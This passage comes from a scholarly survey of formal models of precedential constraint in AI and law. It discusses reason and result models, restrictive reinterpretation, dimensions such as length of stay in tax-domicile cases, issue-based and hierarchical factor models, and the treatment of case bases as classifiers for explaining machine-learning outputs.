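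The ranking and Raz's rule account permit the same decisions, but the ranking seems to explain more. If courts must not contradict how earlier courts weighed reasons, Raz and Simpson's conditions follow from the ranking, whereas under the rule account they need a separate justification. A defender of rules could reply that the ranking merely restates Raz's account, and a list of permitted decisions could not settle the matter because it would be the same under both.

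Some legal theorists interpret the constraint through exclusionary reasons instead, an idea that goes back to Raz. On their view, c2 requires a later court to disregard π1 when δ5 is present, rather than to treat δ5 as weightier than π1. The permitted decisions are the same on both readings, because a court must disregard exactly those reasons that the ranking places lower. The exclusionary reading suits English judges who have followed precedents while calling the required ruling "fallacious" or "bordering on the absurd", since they need not pretend to agree with the earlier court's weighing.

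It also makes the lack of transitivity less puzzling. If a colonel tells a soldier to ignore a drunken major, the soldier should not conclude that he may also ignore a sober captain, even though a captain ranks below a major. Weighing may still be the better account of precedents that are only persuasive, since a court may find that other considerations outweigh them.

### Rereading a precedent's reasons

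Restrictive reinterpretation threatens all of this because it changes the first court's rule after the fact. In an example from Mullins, a court holds that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry her dog. The court's reason is that the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court did not rely on that. A later court, deciding a case about an unleashed assistance dog, reinterprets the precedent as covering only leashed ones.

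Real courts also narrow earlier precedents. English law once held that employers were not liable when one employee injured another. Before that doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided applying it by limiting the old precedents to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

Distinguishing adds rankings to the case base, whereas restrictive reinterpretation only removes them. Mullins proves that restrictive reinterpretation cannot make a consistent case base inconsistent. It also cannot free a court from an outcome that the result model requires. But if courts may reread every precedent as narrowly as possible, every rule cites all of the winner's factors, and the reason model collapses into the result model. For instance, adding π3 to c1's rule frees the court that faces {π1, π2, δ1}.

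One way to avoid the collapse is to treat the missing leash as a new factor for the airline, so that the later court is distinguishing the precedent. This works for the dog but not in general, because the absence of a factor that favours one side does not always favour the other. In a trade secrets case, for example, a bribe favours the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe does not favour the defendant. According to Mullins, Broughton has also shown that one very plausible way of including such negative factors collapses into the result model.

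Horty classifies restrictive reinterpretation as implied overruling. Lamond counts it as a second form of distinguishing, but thinks the label does not matter for most purposes. Mullins calls it *constrained overruling*, because the old facts and outcome still bind. He would therefore allow it only in courts with the power to overrule.

He also argues that repeatedly using a rule makes it harder to reinterpret. Suppose a second court also relied on the dog being an assistance animal, in a case where the passenger had bought the dog a ticket but had no leash. A later court cannot reinterpret the rule in both precedents as requiring a leash, because there was none in the second. Reinterpreting only the first would look opportunistic, especially if the second court had expressly applied the first court's rule.

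Mullins is inclined to treat this as a demand for coherence rather than a strict legal limit. This makes his defence modest, since a supreme court willing to look unprincipled could still confine its own precedents to their facts. Its reasons would therefore bind lower courts more firmly than they bind the supreme court itself.

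## Later models with graded facts, intermediate concepts and machine classifiers

The 2012 definition gives each case a single rule, treats every factor as present or absent, and moves from factors to outcome in one step. Researchers in AI and law have since relaxed each of these simplifications. Most of their proposals are formal, with proofs and a few worked cases but few tests on large collections of decisions.

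Rigoni (2015), in *An improved factor based approach to precedential constraint*, first addressed the assumption that each case has a single rule. Courts sometimes give several grounds for a decision and say that each would have been enough. In one of his examples, a judge awarded a defendant attorney's fees on three separate grounds. Such a case needs several rules, each ranking its own reason above all the losing side's factors. If the c1 court had held that π1 and π2 were each sufficient, it would have ranked each alone above the defendant's four factors, which would bind later courts more tightly than ranking only the joint reason {π1, π2} above them.

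Rigoni also noticed that some precedents establish which questions later courts should ask rather than how to rank reasons. In *Lemon v Kurtzman* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against two states that gave public money to religious schools and set out a three-part test for such programmes. A ranking of the factors in *Lemon* would leave out this test, which is the part of the decision that matters for later cases.

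### Facts that come in degrees

Treating a factor as only present or absent loses information. Suppose a plaintiff with a unique product lost because they had disclosed their secret to outsiders. A later plaintiff, also with a unique product, has disclosed the secret in a public forum. CATO has a separate, stronger factor for public disclosure, so the precedent's rule does not apply, even though the later plaintiff's case is weaker. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, suggest recording the weaker factor alongside the stronger one. That works for two grades of disclosure but would be clumsy for a quantity such as a number of months.

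The standard example of such a quantity is the length of a stay abroad in a dispute over tax domicile. A longer stay favours a change of domicile, and so does a larger share of income earned abroad. The result model extends easily to these dimensions. A precedent forces the same outcome if the new case is at least as favourable to that outcome on every dimension.

The reason model is harder to extend. Suppose a taxpayer stayed abroad for 30 months and earned 60% of their income there, and the court found for change, ruling that 12 months was long enough. A later taxpayer stayed 24 months and earned 75% of their income abroad, so the precedent ought to settle the case. Prakken points out in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (2021) that the precedent does not settle it in Horty's first dimensional model.

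Horty's reasons there compare a value with a reference point, such as "the stay was at least 12 months" for one side or "the stay was at most 24 months" for the other. The second reason holds for the new taxpayer but did not hold in the precedent, so the court may treat it as a new reason and distinguish the precedent. Since a new case that falls short of the precedent on any dimension supplies such a reason, the model becomes equivalent to the result model. Horty published a revision in 2020 that avoids this equivalence.

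Rigoni's 2018 model gives each dimension a *switching point*. Values on one side favour one party, those on the other favour the opponent, and there may be a neutral band between them. In Prakken's illustration, a stay of 18 months or more favours change and one of 6 months or less favours no change. For income, the corresponding thresholds are 60% and 30%.

In one example, a taxpayer kept his old house, stayed abroad for 30 months and earned 75% of his income there. The court found for change because he had stayed at least 24 months. A later taxpayer also kept his house, but stayed 27 months and earned 50% abroad. Under Rigoni's model, the court must find for change again. The stay satisfies the rule, the first decision already ranked a stay of at least 24 months above keeping the house, and earning 50% abroad favours neither side. The result model would leave the court free to decide either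 way, because the second taxpayer's stay was shorter and his share of income earned abroad was lower.

Prakken objects that somebody has to fix the switching points in advance. It is often unclear whether earning 60% of income abroad counts for or against change, and the answer may depend on the rest of the case. Horty's reference points reduce this problem because they belong to individual decisions, but someone still has to find them in the judgment. People do usually agree that more income abroad makes change more plausible.

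In Prakken's own reason model, a precedent forces its outcome if the new case is at least as favourable on every dimension that the precedent's rule mentions. This is easier to apply, but it can be too rigid. If the rule says only that 12 months abroad is enough, a taxpayer who spent 24 months abroad but earned only 1% of their income there must also win a change of domicile. Prakken considers letting courts distinguish on the dimensions that the rule leaves out, but he leaves open which values should count. If only less favourable values count, the rule might as well have listed every dimension. If any different value counts, a court could distinguish the precedent because the new taxpayer earned more abroad, even though that favours a change of domicile.

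His test for a forced decision is less controversial. Prakken proves that, instead of ruling out every possible rule for the other side, it is enough to compare the new facts F with each precedent in turn. If the case base is consistent, it forces a decision for s exactly when some precedent ⟨X, r, s⟩ satisfies

Premise(r) ⊆ F and F(s̄) ⊆ X(s̄).

A precedent forces the same outcome when its reason is present again and the other side has no new factors. Anything that breaks either condition is a *relevant difference*. In the dispute {π1, π2, π5, δ5, δ7}, the relevant differences from c1 are δ5 and δ7, and the only one from c2 is π5. Since the dispute differs relevantly from both precedents, the court may decide either way. The earlier check of individual rules gave the same result but took ten comparisons instead of two.

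The test also shows when it matters whether the absence of a factor counts for the other side. On the facts {π1, π2, δ1}, c1 forces a win for the plaintiff. If the missing π3 counted as a factor for the defendant, it would be a new one, and the court would be free to decide for either side. Under the result model nothing changes, because the missing π3 is a relevant difference anyway. Bench-Capon and Atkinson think negating factors is a mistake. If a case lacks the factor for disclosure to outsiders, the plaintiff may have told nobody, told too few people to matter, or revealed the secret in public, which is worse.

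In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2023) also reject putting dimensions into reasons. They argue that dimensions matter only when a court turns facts into factors. For example, whether the fact that a taxpayer's stay lasted 24 months is a reason for anything is a legal judgment, which may depend on how much the taxpayer earned.

They plot length of stay against share of income on a chart. Past decisions mark out an area where the income was sufficient given the length of the stay, and another where it was not. Cases between the two are open to argument. A very short stay, such as a month, is never enough, whatever the income. Once the court has settled which factors are present, the 2012 model applies unchanged.

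This keeps the definition of constraint simple, but courts must first know which points on the chart past decisions have settled. As Bench-Capon and Atkinson said in 2021, the result model, the reason model or Rigoni's switching points could each be used to determine this. How much the choice matters varies with the area of law. Ten of HYPO's thirteen dimensions had only two values, and only one of the thirteen, security measures, could favour either side, so plain factors lose fairly little in trade secrets law. Tax domicile looks harder to represent with plain factors.

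### Deciding issue by issue

The reason model can fail to require an obvious result when a dispute combines questions that earlier courts settled separately. Suppose that in one precedent security measures outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering. In another, the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders but restricted what they could do with it, and the restrictions outweighed the disclosures. A new dispute has all four factors. The plaintiff should surely win, yet under the model the court may find for the defendant by relying on reverse engineering and disclosure together, because neither precedent contained both.

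Bench-Capon and Atkinson's remedy is to apply the reason model to each legal issue instead of the whole case. For trade secrets they take the issues from the Restatement of Torts:

- The plaintiff wins if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it.
- Information is a trade secret if it was valuable and the plaintiff kept it secret.
- The defendant misappropriated it by using improper means, or by using it despite a confidential relationship.

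Precedents constrain how a court resolves each issue, and the outcome then follows logically from how the issues are resolved. A defendant can no longer distinguish a precedent on the issue of secrecy by pointing to a factor that bears only on value.

They try this on six real cases, in an order chosen for illustration. Earlier decisions force the outcome of only *Bryce* when the model compares whole cases, but they also force *Mason* and *Boeing* when it compares issues. The product in *Mason* was unique but could be reverse-engineered, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret in negotiations to a defendant who knew it was confidential. One precedent had ranked uniqueness above reverse engineering on the issue of value, and another had ranked the defendant's knowledge above the disclosure on the issue of confidentiality. Together these precedents require a decision for the plaintiff, although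 a court comparing whole cases could distinguish both.

The judges in *Mason* did something similar. To decide whether the information was a trade secret, they relied on three precedents without discussing unrelated aspects of those cases. However, they seem to have weighed the plaintiff's security measures against reverse engineering, whereas the scheme lists security measures under secrecy and not under value. Bench-Capon and Atkinson acknowledge this and suggest that the grouping may need to change. The method therefore depends on assigning each factor to the right issues, which itself requires legal analysis.

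They also cite Brüninghaus and Ashley's tests of IBP, a program that predicts outcomes issue by issue. It reached a prediction in 99.5% of cases, against 73.1% for a system that compared whole cases. This is decent evidence that precedents support predictions in more cases when cases are divided into issues, but IBP does not use the reason model, so the tests do not evaluate that model.

### The ice cream dispute

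Bench-Capon and Atkinson remarked that a finer division into issues would constrain more decisions. Canavotto and Horty moved in that direction in 2023 with a hierarchical reason model that includes *intermediate factors*. These are more abstract findings that basic factors support and that in turn bear on the outcome. Each step in a court's justification adds to the ranking, so a later court must respect how earlier courts weighed the intermediate findings as well as the basic ones.

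Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), illustrate the model with two parents, Jo and Jack, who decide whether a child may have ice cream. A child who folds their clothes or makes their bed has tidied their room and so behaved at home, which favours ice cream. A child who is inattentive in class or interrupts the teacher has misbehaved at school, which counts against it. In Bench-Capon's simplified version, Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and Jo let him have ice cream. Emma, who made her bed but interrupted her teacher, now asks Jack for ice cream.

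In the hierarchical model, Jo ranked behaving at home above misbehaving at school. Emma also did both, so Jack must say yes. The flat 2012 model records only that Jo ranked folding clothes above inattention. Neither factor is present in Emma's case, so Jack may refuse.

The flat model can also be stricter than the hierarchical one. Suppose that Max had handed in his homework too, and that Jo therefore concluded he had behaved at school. She would not have weighed good behaviour at home against bad behaviour at school, so on the hierarchical model Jack could refuse a child who folded their clothes but was inattentive and handed in no homework. Canavotto and Horty's method of flattening the decision, however, keeps folded clothes as Jo's only reason and ranks it above inattention, which obliges Jack to say yes.

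Bench-Capon attributes this last result to the flattening. He thinks the homework should be part of the reason because it cancelled out the inattention. Canavotto and Horty answer that parents do not give treats for homework, since they expect it anyway. They call the homework an *enabler*, which lets another reason take effect without being a reason itself, and admit that the standard reason model does not account for enablers. Adding the homework to the reason looks like the easier repair, since it frees Jack without a new kind of factor.

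The disagreement over Emma's original request is more serious. Bench-Capon argues that basic factors can establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths. Jack may think that interrupting a teacher is much worse than daydreaming, and so refuse Emma without contradicting Jo's decision about Max. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* (2023), Bench-Capon finds the same pattern in two real trade secrets cases. Security measures outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering in *Mason*, but competitors' existing knowledge of the information outweighed them in *MBL v Diekman*. If *Mason* is decided first, a hierarchy that groups both of the defendants' factors under "availability" forces the wrong result in *MBL*.

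He concludes that intermediate factors should help to explain decisions but should not constrain them. The two cases only partly support him, because he chose that grouping to illustrate the problem. They show that a crude hierarchy misleads, but not whether a better one would.

Canavotto and Horty do not dispute his reading of trade secrets law, but they are interested in normative reasoning more generally. They say that flattening Jo's decision hides her real reason, that good behaviour at home mattered more. They add that basic factors also bind courts only where courts broadly agree on them. This is a fair defence of intermediate factors, but as Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) point out in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, it does not deal with differences in strength.

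Their own reply concerns a hierarchical version of the *result* model. In that model, Max's case forces ice cream for Emma only if someone has already recorded that she tidied her room. Without that finding, the model traces Max's ice cream back to his good behaviour, then to his tidy room and then to his folded clothes. Emma did not fold her clothes, so Jack does not have to give her ice cream.

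This alone does not capture the idea that interrupting is worse than inattention. For that, Prakken and van Woerkom turn the intermediate factors into dimensions:

1. They give Max a 2 for behaviour at home and a 3 for behaviour at school. Emma gets a 3 for behaviour at home, because making a bed tidies a room more than folding clothes does. Her score for school is still open.
2. Max's case forces ice cream for Emma only if she did at least as well as he did in both places.
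3. She did at home. At school she interrupted the teacher and Max did not, so his case does not guarantee her a 3.
4. Jack may therefore refuse. If Emma had merely been inattentive, like Max, he would have to say yes.

So a hierarchy need not give the result that Bench-Capon objects to, but someone has to grade the intermediate findings, and the grades in this example are stipulated. Prakken and van Woerkom also argue that bribes differ in seriousness, so if unequal strength is a reason to distrust intermediate factors, it is equally a reason to distrust the basic factors that Bench-Capon relies on. Their solution did not yet extend to Canavotto and Horty's model, because nobody had built a hierarchical reason model with dimensions when they wrote.

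### Case bases as classifiers

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats a case base as an incomplete classifier that maps every possible fact situation to π, δ or "?", where "?" means that either decision would be consistent with precedent. If the classifier assigns a situation to one side, it must also assign to that side every situation with at least the same factors in that side's favour and no additional factors against it.

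To enter a precedent, they drop the winner's factors that the court did not rely on. For c1, the classifier must therefore label {π1, π2, δ1, δ2, δ3, δ4} as π. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier of this kind fits all its precedents. In their proof, they construct one using the same two conditions as Prakken's test for a forced decision, and it assigns "?" to every situation that no precedent controls. They can also represent the result model by keeping all the precedent's factors.

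The translation is purely formal, but it allows methods for explaining classifiers to be applied to precedents. One kind of explanation lists features that guarantee the outcome. For c1, these are the presence of π1 and π2 and the absence of any defendant's factor that was not in the case. The court's stated reason includes only the presence of π1 and π2. Another kind identifies a change that would have altered the result. Suppose one plaintiff won because the defendant had deceived them, although the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it. A second plaintiff had the same two facts against them and lost, even though the defendant had paid a bribe. The lack of deception explains the second result, because if the defendant had also deceived the second plaintiff, the first case would have required a decision in that plaintiff's favour.

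Other researchers apply precedent to machine-learning systems. Prakken and Rosa Ratsma developed and experimentally tested a method that treats training examples as decided cases. To justify an output, the method cites a similar training example with the same label and then argues about the differences, much as HYPO did. *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) extends the underlying theory so that such arguments can pass through intermediate concepts.

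Both use only the result model. This makes sense because a training example has features and a label but no judge's statement of which features were decisive.

Van Woerkom and colleagues work with four trade secrets factors. Suppose a training example labelled "plaintiff" includes a bribe, a nondisclosure agreement and a disclosure in negotiations, but no security measures. This example justifies a learned system's decision for the plaintiff in any new case with a bribe and a nondisclosure agreement. The other two factors cannot make the new case weaker for the plaintiff than the example, because the example already includes the disclosure, the only factor that favours the defendant.

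This justification is less convincing when the training data are inconsistent. If the data also contain an example with all four factors and the label "defendant", the plaintiff in that example lost with a stronger case. A critic could cite it for the opposite output, even on the exact facts of the first example. Even when the data are consistent, the cited example shows that the output fits the data but does not show how the system arrived at it.

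Missing information causes a further problem. Suppose a training example whose only factor is a bribe is labelled "plaintiff". It forces the same outcome in a new case where the bribe is the only known factor. If it then emerges that the new plaintiff disclosed the secret in negotiations, the example no longer forces an outcome in that case.
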